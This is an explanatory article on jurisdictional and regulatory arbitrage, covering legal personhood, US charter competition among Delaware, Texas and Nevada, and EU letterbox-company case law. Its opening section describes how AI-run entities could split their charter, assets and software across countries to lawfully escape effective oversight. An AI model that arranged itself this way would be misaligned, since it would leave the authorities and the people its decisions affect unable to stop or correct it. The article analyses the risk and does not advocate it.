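# Jurisdictional and regulatory arbitrage by AI-run entities

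## What are jurisdictional arbitrage and AI-run entities?

Jurisdictional arbitrage is the practice of changing which jurisdiction's law governs an activity while leaving the activity largely unchanged. A jurisdiction is a country, state or zone that makes and enforces its own law, or its authority to do so. A shipowner who registers a vessel in Panama and runs it between Rotterdam and Shanghai may be practising jurisdictional arbitrage, and so may a multinational that places its patents in a subsidiary where profits are taxed lightly. An AI-run entity is a legal entity, usually a company, in which an AI system makes the ordinary decisions, such as which orders to accept, whom to pay and what price to quote. It may have human owners or none. The two subjects are related because an organisation that consists of software and a registration has little to tie it to any one place.

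### Legal persons

In law, a person is anything that can hold rights and duties. Chesterman (2026) notes in *From Slaves to Synths?* that nearly all legal systems recognise two kinds. Natural persons are human beings, who have this status because they are human. Juridical persons are entities that a state has granted the status, most commonly companies, but also temples in India and a river in New Zealand.

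Legal personality lets a company own a warehouse, sign a lease and sue a supplier in its own name. Its shareholders do not own the warehouse, and if the company fails they ordinarily lose no more than they paid for their shares. The House of Lords settled this separation for English law in *Salomon v A Salomon & Co* (1897). Aron Salomon, a boot manufacturer, had sold his business to a company in which he held all but six of the 20,007 shares. When it collapsed, the liquidator wanted him to pay its debts. The Lords refused because the company was legally a different person from him. Courts will still "pierce the veil" and hold the people behind a company liable where they have used it for fraud.

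Lawyers disagree about whether a company is shorthand for a bargain among its members, a creation of the state, or a social actor with its own interests. In Chesterman's view, whichever theory is right, the state decides in practice whether to recognize a company. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, write that a firm must register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts. So every company begins with a tie to at least the jurisdiction that registered it.

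AI systems fall into neither class of person. Chesterman argues that most states could make an AI system a legal person, but that none has to, and none should for now. His main worry is that engineers and manufacturers would use its legal personality to avoid liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person and owned nothing, someone who won damages against it would collect nothing. An AI system also doesn't need legal personality to trade. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act validates contracts that software makes, and the law treats the software as an extension of whoever uses it. An AI system can act with money and contracts separate from any human's by running a company, which is already a legal person.

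### Connecting factors

When an activity involves several countries, the rules that determine whose law applies are called the conflict of laws, or private international law. Riles (2014), in *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage*, gives the example of a contract made over the internet between a bank in London and a bank in the Cayman Islands, concerning assets in Singapore. The rules use connecting factors, which are facts that tie a person or an activity to a jurisdiction. Tax, criminal and regulatory statutes have their own connecting factors, which vary by field of law.

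| Connecting factor | Fields that rely on it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Place of registration | Company law in the US and UK; ships; US corporate tax residence | Delaware law governs the duties of a Delaware company's directors, even if all of them live in Texas |
| Place of management | Corporate tax residence in many countries; company law in some; insolvency in the EU | A Jersey company whose board takes its decisions in London may be resident in the UK for tax |
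| Location of assets | Title to land; property taxes; seizure by creditors | French law governs title to a house in Nice, whoever owns it |
| Place of the act | Criminal law; licensing; workplace safety | A factory in Ohio must meet American safety rules, wherever its owner has its charter |
| Place of the effects | Competition law; data protection; consumer protection; value added tax | US antitrust law can reach a cartel that foreign firms form abroad to raise American prices |
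| Nationality or residence of those in control | Sanctions; screening of foreign investment; tax rules on foreign subsidiaries | US sanctions bind an American citizen who runs a company in Dubai |

The table is simplified, since many statutes use two or three factors at once and countries differ. Some have tied company law to the real seat, the place from which people actually manage the company, rather than to the place of registration. Several jurisdictions can also have a valid claim on the same firm at once. How hard each factor is to change matters most for arbitrage. A company can change its registration with some filings and a fee, but moving the effects of its business means giving up its customers.

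### Regulatory arbitrage

Jurisdictional arbitrage is a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies while its economic substance stays much the same. The usual starting point is an article by Victor Fleischer, then a law professor at the University of Colorado. According to its abstract, quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), the practice uses "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment", and the parties restructure the deal to cut regulatory costs "without unduly altering" its economics.

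*Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) recounts Fleischer's example of a company that incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. The company would do best to incorporate in Delaware if its only concern were keeping its managers working for its owners. Its business is the same in either case. Fleischer argues that the choice is rational as long as the regulatory saving exceeds the added transaction costs.

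Riles argues that an arbitrage opportunity requires two conditions. Two products or arrangements must be similar enough in function that one can replace the other, and the legal difference between them must be fairly stable and large enough to repay the cost of exploiting it. For example, an investor does not care whether a bank books a swap (a contract to exchange payments) through its New York or Dubai office, so the bank books it in Dubai if complying with Dubai's rules is cheaper and likely to stay so. Riles also distinguishes jurisdictional arbitrage from categorical arbitrage, which exploits a difference between two legal categories and does not require a border. An offshore fund that offers what an investment bank offers, without legally being a bank, does both.

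Ordinary arbitrage tends to eliminate the price difference it exploits, because traders buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one, which pushes the two prices together. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that regulatory arbitrage does not have this effect. Suppose a $100 share costs a bank another 1 percent in capital requirements, while a derivative with the same payoff costs it only 0.5 percent. The bank pays $101 for the share and $100.50 for the equivalent derivative. Trading cannot close this gap because the regulation creates it, so only a change in the regulation can remove it.

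Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, complains that there is little agreement on what "regulatory arbitrage" covers and that some writers apply it to legal avoidance of every age and kind. He traces the term to discussions of offshore finance in the era of deregulation. The practice is not always harmful. Riles gives the example of national accounting conventions that survive from habit, reflect no real policy and hinder trade; arbitrage around them may do some good. Cauble (2017), in *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, concludes that inconsistency between two regulatory regimes is not necessarily a problem in itself. An instrument can count as debt for tax and as equity for bank capital rules, and the two regimes may have good reasons to differ.

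### Avoidance, evasion and relocation

Suppose a company's board meets in London, and the company would pay less tax if it were resident in Dublin. If the directors start meeting and deciding in Dublin, and little else changes, the company is avoiding tax by changing the fact its tax depends on. If they keep deciding in London but record the meetings as held in Dublin, it is evading tax, which is unlawful. If the company moves its staff and directors to Dublin because the engineers it needs live there, it has relocated for business reasons, though its tax bill may fall by the same amount as in the other two cases.

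The boundaries are less clear than the example suggests. Pollman cites the legal scholar Leo Katz's word "avoision" for conduct that nobody can confidently classify as avoidance or evasion. Borek, Frattarelli and Hart (2014), in *Tax Shelters or Efficient Tax Planning?*, note that courts have developed several tests to distinguish transactions with a real business purpose from those that exist largely for the tax result. Congress wrote one of these tests into section 7701(o) of the US tax code in 2010. To pass, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax effect, and the taxpayer must also have a substantial purpose other than tax. A transaction can fail this test without being fraudulent. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Report on Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine* (2011), failure brings a strict-liability penalty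 of 20 percent of the resulting understatement of tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the arrangement.

This is one reason to be careful with the phrase "perfectly legal", which Partnoy thinks scholars should stop applying to regulatory arbitrage in general. He would have them ask what the decision-makers intended and expected, and whether those people reasonably believed that the transaction deserved its favourable treatment. Both his proposal and the American statute depend partly on purpose, so it is not obvious how either would work where an AI system chose the structure and no human formed a view about it.

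### Charter, assets and operations

A company's charter (the registration that makes it a legal person), assets and operations can be in different places and move separately. For example, a hypothetical firm called Halyard sells bookkeeping software to small businesses and private individuals in Germany. Its charter is in the British Virgin Islands, its directors run it from Singapore, and its servers are in Iceland.

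British Virgin Islands law governs the relations among Halyard, its directors and its shareholders. Singapore will probably treat Halyard as tax-resident, because it is controlled and managed there. Icelandic police with a warrant can search the servers. German and EU law protect German consumers, and Halyard must charge German value added tax when it sells to them. All four sets of rules apply at once, and Halyard may comply fully with each.

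Halyard can transfer its charter to another registry that accepts incoming companies, and its customers will notice nothing. It can copy its software to a data centre in another country in an afternoon, or assign the copyright to a new subsidiary by contract. Its directors can move to Dubai and run the firm from there, though this takes longer because they have families and leases. The German rules will still apply after any of these moves unless Halyard stops selling in Germany.

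Real firms have made each kind of move. Talley's *Corporate Inversions and the Unbundling of Regulatory Competition* describes US companies that moved their residency abroad through an acquisition for tax reasons but kept their shares listed at home. Shortly before the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, Facebook rewrote its terms so that its US headquarters, instead of its Irish office, handled the data of about 1.5 billion users outside Europe. Facebook could not do the same for its European users, whom the regulation protects because of where they are.

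The Scandinavian founders of the file-sharing service Kazaa started it in the Netherlands and, after litigation there, sold the application to a company chartered in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law. The buyer ran the service from Sydney, and in *Universal Music Australia v Sharman License Holdings* (2005) the Federal Court of Australia held it liable for authorising copyright infringement despite its Vanuatu charter.

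Pollman asks why firms do not engage in more arbitrage when there are so many legal differences to exploit. Part of her answer is bundling, which means that a firm that wants one of a place's laws usually has to accept the rest, along with the local workforce, the local investors and whatever the place offers the executives who would have to live there. Fleischer's list of constraints includes anti-avoidance rules, transaction costs, politics, and the ethics and reputations of the lawyers who advise on such plans, though he doubts that the lawyers' ethics and reputations matter much. Many of these constraints depend on people, and an AI-run entity may have few people in it.

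### The range of AI-run entities

The mildest case of an AI-run entity is a firm with human owners and an AI manager. For example, three partners might own an online shop and let an AI system order stock, set prices and answer complaints. Small businesses of roughly this kind already exist. The owners can switch the system off, they bear the losses, and regulators can find them.

In the second case, a human director signs whatever the AI system produces. The director is named in the company register and can be summoned by a court, but does not weigh the decisions. Offshore centres have long supplied such nominee directors to human clients. Behind a nominee there is normally a beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the entity, and investigators try to identify that person. Where software gives the instructions, investigators may still find a human owner, but that owner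 may know very little about what the company does.

An ownerless entity has no members or shareholders. The form is older than AI. In many countries, for example, a foundation is a fund that a founder dedicates to a purpose and a board administers. If an AI system in effect takes over the board's judgement, no human owner gains from the entity's profits or has a stake that a fine would reduce. There have been proposals in both Delaware and Argentina to host AI-run companies. A company register typically records directors and sometimes owners, but not who or what makes the decisions, so an outsider could easily mistake any of these entities for an ordinary firm.

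Hadfield and Koh set out two ways to hold AI agents to account, and each fits one end of this range. The first is to require every agent to have a registered human or company that is answerable for whatever it does. But few legal systems make people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent, and owners are giving agents increasingly general instructions. The second is to give the agent legal personality, with assets in its own name that a court can seize. This works only while the assets stay within the court's reach, and a company can move its assets.

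A human-run company can have a supervisor and still go largely unsupervised. Riles opens with the American International Group, an insurer chartered in Delaware with its main office in New York. In 2008 trades by a subsidiary's London office nearly destroyed it and left American taxpayers exposed for $182 billion. US insurance and finance regulators had little power over the trading. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was nominally in charge, and its director later compared that responsibility to "a gnat on an elephant". The French banking regulator had accepted this supervision as sufficient under EU rules, and afterwards denied having any authority over the unit.

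An AI-run entity might be able to obey every law that applies to it and still escape effective oversight. Oversight is effective if some authority can learn what the entity is doing and make it stop, which in practice requires a person or an asset within that authority's reach. If an entity breaks the law by falsifying its records or defying a court order, the remedy is better enforcement. Lawful exit, where an entity leaves a jurisdiction's authority in a way that jurisdiction's own law permits, is harder to address. For example, an entity might be chartered in one country, keep its money in a second and run its software in a third, complying with the rules of each, while its decisions affect people in a fourth country whose authorities can't summon anyone or seize any assets.

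## How did US states come to compete for company charters?

American company charters are the best-studied case of jurisdictional arbitrage, because a firm in the United States can change which state's company law governs it without moving anything else. A restaurant chain with every kitchen in Ohio can be a Delaware company. Its founders file a certificate with the Delaware Division of Corporations, name an agent in the state to receive legal papers, and pay a fee. Delaware law then determines what the directors owe the shareholders, and an Ohio judge who hears a dispute between them will apply it.

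### The internal affairs doctrine

The Ohio judge is following the internal affairs doctrine, the rule that the law of the place of incorporation governs relations among a company, its managers and its owners. It covers matters such as how shareholders elect directors, whether a director may sell property to the company, and who may sue on the company's behalf. The usual justification is that a listed company may have shareholders in all fifty states, and its directors could not follow fifty different sets of duties. The US Supreme Court gave this reason in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), when it struck down an Illinois takeover statute that applied to companies incorporated in other states.

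Under that reasoning, a company need not do business in the state whose law it chooses. Many European countries avoided this result by applying the law of a company's real seat, until EU law restricted the practice. Similarly, a California statute applies some of the state's shareholder protections to companies chartered elsewhere that do most of their business in California and have mostly Californian shareholders. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court declined to follow the California statute and applied Delaware law to a Delaware company.

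Laws that protect people outside the company depend on factors other than where it is chartered. Tesla has made cars in Fremont, California, under a Delaware charter and then under a Texas one. California's wage rules, air-pollution limits and criminal law applied to the factory throughout, and its consumer law applied to cars sold in the state. Federal securities law applies to listed companies whichever state they choose. Moving a charter mostly lets a firm change the rules governing the relationship between its managers and its shareholders.

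### From New Jersey to Delaware

For much of the nineteenth century, state charters tightly limited a company's size and purpose, and usually barred it from owning shares in other companies. This was a problem for the industrial combinations of the 1880s, which had pooled their shares under trustees, because state courts were starting to break them up. New Jersey's legislators began to lift the ban on owning shares in 1888. A New Jersey company could then buy control of its competitors in other states, and in 1899 Standard Oil reorganised itself around a New Jersey company. The state charged these companies a franchise tax, an annual payment for keeping a charter. By the early 1900s, this revenue had let New Jersey pay off its debt and stop levying a property tax for state purposes.

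Delaware's legislators copied much of the New Jersey statute in 1899 and charged less, but New Jersey stayed ahead until 1913. That year Governor Woodrow Wilson, shortly before he became President, signed seven antitrust laws known as the Seven Sisters, which restricted the holding companies that had made the state attractive. Firms began to register in Delaware instead. New Jersey repealed most of the laws within a few years, but the business did not come back. ExxonMobil, the successor to Standard Oil's New Jersey company, kept its New Jersey charter until July 2026, when it moved to Texas.

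### What Delaware earns from charters

At the end of 2025 Delaware had 2,287,728 registered entities, more than two for every resident, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics*. They include over two-thirds of the Fortune 500. Delaware also has more than half of all US public companies, according to Taft's *Is the Reincorporation of Public Companies Away From Delaware (DEXIT) a Thing?*

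The Division collected $2,050.4 million in fiscal year 2025, of which $1,846.5 million came from annual taxes and the rest from filing fees. Limited liability companies pay a flat $300 a year (Spotlight Delaware, *Civics 101*, 2026). There are 1.65 million of them, so they would bring in about $496 million if all paid. Corporations pay more as they grow, up to a cap of $250,000.

Spotlight Delaware (2026) describes this income as about a third of the state's revenue, which looks a little high. *Delaware's latest revenue forecast shows boost to budget bottom line* (Bouthier, 2026) reports a forecast of $7.46 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, and the Division's 2025 receipts would be about 27 percent of that. Adding unclaimed property brings the share to about a third. This property, such as dormant bank accounts and uncashed dividends, brings in nearly $400 million a year, some of which goes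 to Delaware because the companies holding it are registered there. With or without it, the income is a large part of why Delaware can do without a general sales tax. The legislature amends its company statutes every year to keep this business, and there has been a proposal for it to admit AI-run companies as well.

### Race to the bottom or race to the top

William Cary, a Columbia law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that the charter business had corrupted company law. In his account, managers decide where a company registers, and Delaware needs the registration fees, so its legislators and judges favour managers over shareholders. Other states then loosen their own laws to keep local firms from leaving. Cary called this a race for the bottom and wanted Congress to set minimum standards for large companies.

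Ralph Winter, then a professor at Yale, replied in 1977 that Cary had overlooked the capital market. If Delaware law let managers take money from shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would pay more to raise capital and would lose business to competitors. An outsider could also buy one cheaply, dismiss its managers and move its charter to a state with better law. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore have a reason to choose law that investors value, so Winter took Delaware's popularity as a sign that its law is good.

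Roberta Romano, also of Yale, developed this argument from 1985 onwards and explained why firms trust Delaware to keep its law that way. The state depends heavily on franchise taxes, so it would lose a lot of revenue if companies left. Its constitution also requires a two-thirds vote of both houses to change the corporation statute, which makes a reversal like New Jersey's unlikely.

Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard argued in 1992 that competition between states improves some parts of company law and worsens others. On filing procedures, for example, managers and shareholders want much the same thing, so competition should improve the law. Their interests diverge on self-dealing, takeovers and shareholder lawsuits. Shareholders can ordinarily vote on a move to another state only if the board proposes it, so they can reject a worse law but can't demand a better one. Suppose a founder owns 20 percent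 of a company, and a lax rule lets him extract $30 million from it. His own shares lose $6 million in value, which leaves him $24 million ahead. A fall in the share price won't deter him, and a state that wants the company's charter has a reason to offer the lax rule. In later work with Alma Cohen, Bebchuk found that states with more anti-takeover statutes kept more of their local firms' charters.

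In *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002), Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar questioned whether states were competing at all. Few states other than Delaware set their franchise taxes in a way that could earn them much from a public company's charter, and none had built a court to match Delaware's Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide company cases without a jury. Most public companies were choosing between Delaware and their home state. If Kahan and Kamar were right, Delaware had close to a monopoly, and neither of the pressures Cary and Winter described was very strong. The legal scholar Mark Roe argued that Delaware's real rival was Congress, which can override state company law.

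### Tiebout's model

The optimistic view draws on a 1956 article about towns by the economist Charles Tiebout. He asked how a government could learn which public services people want when voters have reason to understate how much they would pay. He argued that households reveal their preferences by moving. A family that cares about schools, for example, settles in a town with good schools and high taxes. With enough towns, each household gets roughly the services it is willing to pay for. Tiebout explicitly stated the assumptions this requires, and some fit company charters better than others.

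| Tiebout's assumption | Fit with company charters |
|---|---|
| Households can move freely | Good: a move takes filings, fees and usually a shareholder vote |
| They know what each town offers | Good for large firms, which have lawyers to compare state laws |
| There are many towns to choose from | Poor: there are fifty states, but few have tried to attract outside firms |
| No job ties anyone to a place | Good: the internal affairs doctrine separates the charter from the business |
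| One town's choices do not affect people in another | Doubtful: a charter can affect investors and creditors who live elsewhere |
| Each town has a best size and seeks residents until it reaches it | Poor: one more charter costs Delaware almost nothing, so it is never full |

Another difference is central to Bebchuk's objection. In Tiebout's model, the household that picks the town also lives there, but in a company, managers pick the law and shareholders bear much of the loss if it is bad. So although a charter is easier to move than a family, that doesn't guarantee the result Tiebout described.

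### Tests of firm value

If Winter is right, Delaware companies should be worth more than similar companies elsewhere, and if Cary is right they should be worth less. Robert Daines tested this in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001), using 4,481 listed US firms from 1981 to 1996. He compared their Tobin's Q (market value divided by the cost of replacing the firm's assets), adjusting for differences such as size, profitability and line of business. Delaware firms were worth up to 5 percent more. They were also more likely to receive a takeover bid, which Daines thought might explain the premium.

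Guhan Subramanian repeated the analysis with data from 1991 to 2002 in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004). Small Delaware firms had a premium until 1996 but not afterwards. Larger firms, which made up 98 percent of his sample by size, had none in any year. These results are weak support for the view that Delaware writes better law.

Firms choose their state, which complicates both studies. If ambitious firms with good lawyers tend to pick Delaware, they may be worth more for reasons unrelated to its law. The absence of a premium is also hard to interpret, because other states have copied a good deal of Delaware's law. If every state had ended up with the same law, a comparison between states would find no difference, whether the race had been to the top or the bottom.

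### The moves to Texas and Nevada

In January 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery cancelled Elon Musk's 2018 Tesla pay package, worth about $56 billion. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick found that Musk had effectively controlled the company in the negotiation and that the directors had not shown the deal was fair. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, moved its charter to Texas the next month. Tesla did the same in June, with 63 percent of the shareholder vote in favor. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the pay package in December 2025, eighteen months after Tesla's move.

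Texas opened a specialist business court in September 2024, and in 2025 it passed SB 29, which lets a company require shareholders to own a minimum stake, set at up to 3 percent of its stock, before they can bring a derivative suit (a suit on the company's behalf). A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026) describes the first major test. A holder of 100 Southwest Airlines shares sued over the board's decision to end free checked bags, and a federal court dismissed the case because he owned too little stock. SpaceX has set its minimum at the full 3 percent, which was worth about $53 billion when the company went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Nevada, which has long marketed itself to managers, also expanded its protections for directors and officers, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Is “DExit” real?* (2026) notes.

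Delaware responded with Senate Bill 21, which the governor signed in March 2025. It dealt mainly with transactions between a company and its controlling shareholder. In its 2024 *Match Group* decision, the Delaware Supreme Court had held that such deals would face the strictest judicial review unless both an independent committee of directors and a vote of the unaffiliated shareholders approved them. SB 21 made either approval sufficient for most deals, but a buyout that takes the company private still needs both. Under the bill, nobody with less than a third of the votes counts as a controlling shareholder. Musk had about 22 percent of Tesla, so McCormick could not have treated him as its controller under this definition.

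The law also applied to past transactions, except those already in court by 17 February 2025. Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged it in a suit over a $117 million asset purchase involving the company's controlling shareholder, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. He argued that the legislature had unlawfully taken power from the Court of Chancery and wiped out shareholders' existing claims. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026, unanimously according to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026).

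Delaware's judges have not tried to stop firms from leaving. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court let Tripadvisor move to Nevada despite the objection that its controlling shareholder wanted protection from lawsuits. According to A&O Shearman, the Court of Chancery more recently dismissed three derivative suits against Tesla's leadership because a company bylaw required shareholders to file them in Texas.

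### How many firms have left

Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* has the most careful count, which covers public companies worth at least $250 million. From January 2024 to 1 July 2026, 33 of them left Delaware for another state and five moved to Delaware. That is a net loss of 28, although Analysis Group gives it as 27. In 2022 and 2023, Delaware had a net gain of four. Departures have since accelerated, with twelve in the first half of 2026, seven to Texas and five to Nevada.

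Daily Journal's *The Race for Corporate America* counts 36 announced moves to Texas and Nevada in 2025 and 29 more by the middle of 2026. These numbers are larger because they cover announcements and include firms, such as ExxonMobil, that left states other than Delaware. The total is small either way. If half of the 3,579 US-based listed companies above Analysis Group's threshold were incorporated in Delaware, about 2 percent of those Delaware companies have left.

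The direct cost to Delaware is even smaller. If all 33 companies had paid the maximum tax, their departure would cost the state $8.25 million a year, or 0.4 percent of what the Division collects. Delaware added about 24,000 corporations in 2025, and Spotlight Delaware reports that they will bring in $13.6 million. Still, Rick Geisenberger, a former state finance secretary, called two years of flat franchise tax revenue during a strong stock market "totally unprecedented". State officials have been sensitive about the subject, and Governor Matt Meyer dismissed a member of the state's financial oversight board who had questioned the lack of data on the charter business.

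Where new companies incorporate may be a better guide to Delaware's future than how many existing ones leave. Delaware's share of initial public offerings was above 80 percent from 2022 to 2024. For 2025, the state claims nearly 70 percent, Analysis Group calculates 77 percent among larger firms, and data from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey, reproduced in *DExit* (2026), show just under 62 percent. Analysis Group's figure rose to 87 percent in the first half of 2026, but Delaware's share by market value in that period was only 7 percent, almost entirely because of SpaceX.

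### Which side the episode supports

Kahan and Kamar's description of states as passive no longer fits Texas or Nevada. Their point that states gain little money from charters has held up better. Texas bases its franchise tax on business done in the state, so a new charter brings in very little. Its politicians presumably want prestige, legal work and a stronger local financial industry.

The evidence on the direction of the race fits Bebchuk's argument best. Texas and Delaware both changed the rules on shareholder suits or on deals with controlling shareholders, where he expected managers' wishes to prevail. As his argument would predict, Foley found that most companies proposing a move between January 2024 and March 2026 were founder-led or had a controlling shareholder. Delaware's legislators rewrote a central part of the state's law after losing very little revenue, probably because they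 feared a larger exodus like New Jersey's. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended SB 21 for the state, acknowledges that supporters wanted to protect franchise revenue.

It is much less clear that shareholders have lost by it, as Cary's theory requires. Some companies without a controlling shareholder have won the vote, including the trucking firm ArcBest with 63 percent and the pawnshop operator FirstCash with 54 percent. Shareholders have also rejected proposals. One at Archer Aviation got only 31 percent, and one at Texas Capital Bancshares failed after the two main proxy advisers, which recommend to investors how to vote, opposed it. A wish for weaker duties also doesn't explain every move. Texas Pacific Land, a landowner with its headquarters and staff in Texas, left Delaware in November 2026. It stated that it had no meaningful connection to Delaware apart from its charter (Texas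 Pacific Land, 2026).

Share price evidence has not settled the matter. *Cross-firm empirical evidence*, from the unsigned website Reincorporation Tracker and so a weak source, examined 47 firms that moved and found an average share price change of 0.16 percent on the day the vote result came out, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Investors had usually expected the result, so prices could already have reflected most of any effect. Winter's argument is stronger for new listings, where founders are selling shares to investors who can pay less if they dislike the charter. Most of those founders still choose Delaware, perhaps partly out of habit, since venture capital investors use standard contracts written for Delaware companies.

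## When does EU law protect a letterbox company?

A letterbox company has an address in the country that registered it but does little or no business there. Under EU law, once a member state has validly registered such a company, the other member states must accept that it exists. They ordinarily may not impose their own company law on it just because its managers and customers are in their territory. This protection is weaker where the owners are seeking a tax advantage.

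The American internal affairs doctrine produces a similar result. Europe reached this result later and less completely, because the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had to override the real seat rule case by case.

### The incorporation and real seat theories

Under the incorporation theory, the law of the country where a company is registered governs it, wherever its managers work. Britain, Ireland, the Netherlands and Denmark have long followed this theory. Under the real seat theory, which Germany and Austria traditionally followed, the law of the place where the company is actually managed governs it. ECGI's *Centros and European Company Law* notes that founders in Europe historically often could not freely choose where to incorporate.

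Suppose two brothers register a company in London and run it from Munich. An English judge would treat it as an English company. Until 2002, a German judge would have applied German law because the company's real seat was in Germany, found that the brothers had never registered a company there, and could have held them personally liable for its debts. German courts placed the real seat where managers turn their basic decisions into day-to-day acts of management, which for most firms meant the head office.

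The real seat theory stops founders from avoiding rules that protect other people. For example, German law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory board of a company with more than 2,000 workers, and founders could otherwise easily avoid this rule by incorporating abroad. But the theory can also cause a company to lose its legal existence when it moves its head office across a border.

### Freedom of establishment

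Article 49 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits restrictions on the freedom of a member state's nationals to set up in business in another member state, including through branches and subsidiaries. Article 54 extends this freedom to companies. A company qualifies if it was formed under a member state's law and has either its registered office, its central administration or its principal place of business within the EU. A company formed in the British Virgin Islands does not qualify, even if it does all its business in Germany.

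The first major case was *Daily Mail* (1988). Daily Mail and General Trust, the British newspaper group's parent, wanted to move its central management to the Netherlands while remaining an English company. It planned to sell assets after the move to avoid British tax on gains they had already made. British law required the Treasury's consent to the move, and the company argued that this restricted its freedom of establishment. The Court disagreed, reasoning that a company exists only through the national law that created it, so that law can decide whether the company may move its management abroad and keep its status.

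### Centros

Unlike *Daily Mail*, the European Court of Justice's *Centros Ltd v Erhvervs- og Selskabsstyrelsen* (1999) concerned a state's power over companies from elsewhere rather than its own. Mr and Mrs Bryde, a Danish couple living in Denmark, had registered Centros in England in May 1992. Nobody had paid in its £100 share capital, and its registered office was the home of a friend of Mr Bryde. The company, of which Mrs Bryde was the director, had never traded.

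That summer she asked the Danish companies board to register a branch of Centros in Denmark, where it would do all its business. Danish law required a private company to have DKK 200,000 of paid-up capital, about 200 times what Centros had on paper. The board refused because it thought the supposed branch was the company's main establishment and the Brydes were using an English charter to get around the capital rule. The Brydes did not deny that this was their purpose.

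The Court ruled for Centros. It accepted that a state may act against people who use EU law fraudulently or abusively, but held that choosing the member state with the least restrictive company law is not in itself an abuse. The treaty gives companies formed in one state the right to operate in another, and the Brydes were using that right. The Court also noted that the rules they had avoided governed how companies are formed rather than how a trade or profession is carried on.

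Denmark could still have justified its refusal as a protection for creditors. The Court applied a four-part test from its earlier case law, under which a national measure that hinders a treaty freedom must:

- apply without discrimination
- serve an imperative requirement in the general interest
- be suitable for achieving that aim
- go no further than necessary to achieve it.

The refusal failed the test. The board said it would have registered the branch if Centros had done some business in England, even though Danish creditors would have faced the same risk. Creditors could also see that they were dealing with an English company, and Denmark had less restrictive options, such as letting public creditors obtain guarantees.

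The point about creditors being on notice is convincing for a bank or a supplier, which can ask for security or refuse to deal, but weak for a pedestrian hit by the company's van. Minimum capital probably wouldn't help the pedestrian much either, since a company can spend the money the day after registration.

### Überseering and Inspire Art

Denmark already followed the incorporation theory, so *Centros* left some doubt about whether real seat countries had to change. *Überseering* (2002) resolved much of that doubt. Überseering, a Dutch company, sued a German firm it had hired to refurbish a garage and a motel in Düsseldorf, claiming the paintwork was defective. By then, two Germans living in Düsseldorf had bought all its shares. The German courts decided that the company's real seat had moved to Germany and that it could not sue because it was not a validly formed German company. The Court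 of Justice held that Germany had to recognise the company's legal capacity under Dutch law.

The Netherlands recognised foreign companies, but a 1997 statute imposed extra duties on those that did all their business in the Netherlands and had no real link with the state of registration. One of these was Inspire Art, an English company that dealt in art from Amsterdam. The statute required it to describe itself as a "formally foreign company" and to have the same minimum capital as a Dutch company, and made its directors personally liable until it complied. In *Inspire Art* (2003) the Court rejected the capital rule and the liability attached to it, along with disclosure duties that went beyond EU law. After this case a host state could not turn a letterbox company away or require it to meet the local capital rules.

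### Registering in Britain

Many small firms took advantage of these rulings. In *Where Do Firms Incorporate?* (2008), Marco Becht, Colin Mayer and Hannes Wagner used directors' addresses to infer where companies registered in Britain came from. They found that founders from other EU states had set up more than 67,000 private limited companies there between 2003 and 2006, including over 40,000 from Germany.

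The main drivers were minimum capital requirements and set-up costs in the founder's home country. A German limited company needed €25,000 of capital and a notary, while an agent could register an English one cheaply within days. The study counted registrations, so it cannot show how many of the companies went on to trade. It does suggest that European founders mostly wanted to avoid an entry cost and, unlike the American companies that choose Delaware, had little reason to care how a court would review a takeover.

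Other states then reduced their own requirements:

| Country | Earlier minimum capital for a private company | Later minimum | Year of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | €7,500 | None | 2003 |
| Germany | €25,000 | €1, for a new type of company that must retain part of its profits | 2008 |
| Netherlands | €18,000 | €0.01 | 2012 |
| Belgium | €18,550 | None | 2019 |
| Spain | €3,000 | €1 | 2022 |

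Denmark had cut its minimum capital requirement to DKK 125,000 before the Court decided *Centros*, and has cut it several more times since. In 2014 it also introduced a type of company that needed only one krone of capital, but abolished it in 2019 after problems with fraud and unpaid tax.

Charter competition probably explains only part of the table, although French and German legislators did have the English company in mind. Wolf-Georg Ringe's *Corporate Mobility in the European Union* (2013) found that German founders had begun to lose interest in English companies before Germany's 2008 reform, and that numbers also fell in Austria, which had not yet reformed. Legislators may also have been responding to the World Bank, which was ranking countries by how cheaply a business could start. EU rules on capital taxes keep registration fees close to the cost of the service, so no member state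 can earn from charters as Delaware does.

From 2021, as a result of Brexit, an English company run from Germany could no longer invoke Article 54 of the treaty. That year an appeal court in Munich went back to the real seat theory for such a company and refused to recognise it as an English limited company.

### Wholly artificial arrangements

The Court has been less tolerant of letterbox companies in tax cases. The British confectionery group Cadbury Schweppes had two finance subsidiaries in Dublin, where a special regime taxed their profits at 10 percent. British law taxed the parent on those profits at the British rate, with credit for the Irish tax. The group argued that this penalised it for setting up in another member state.

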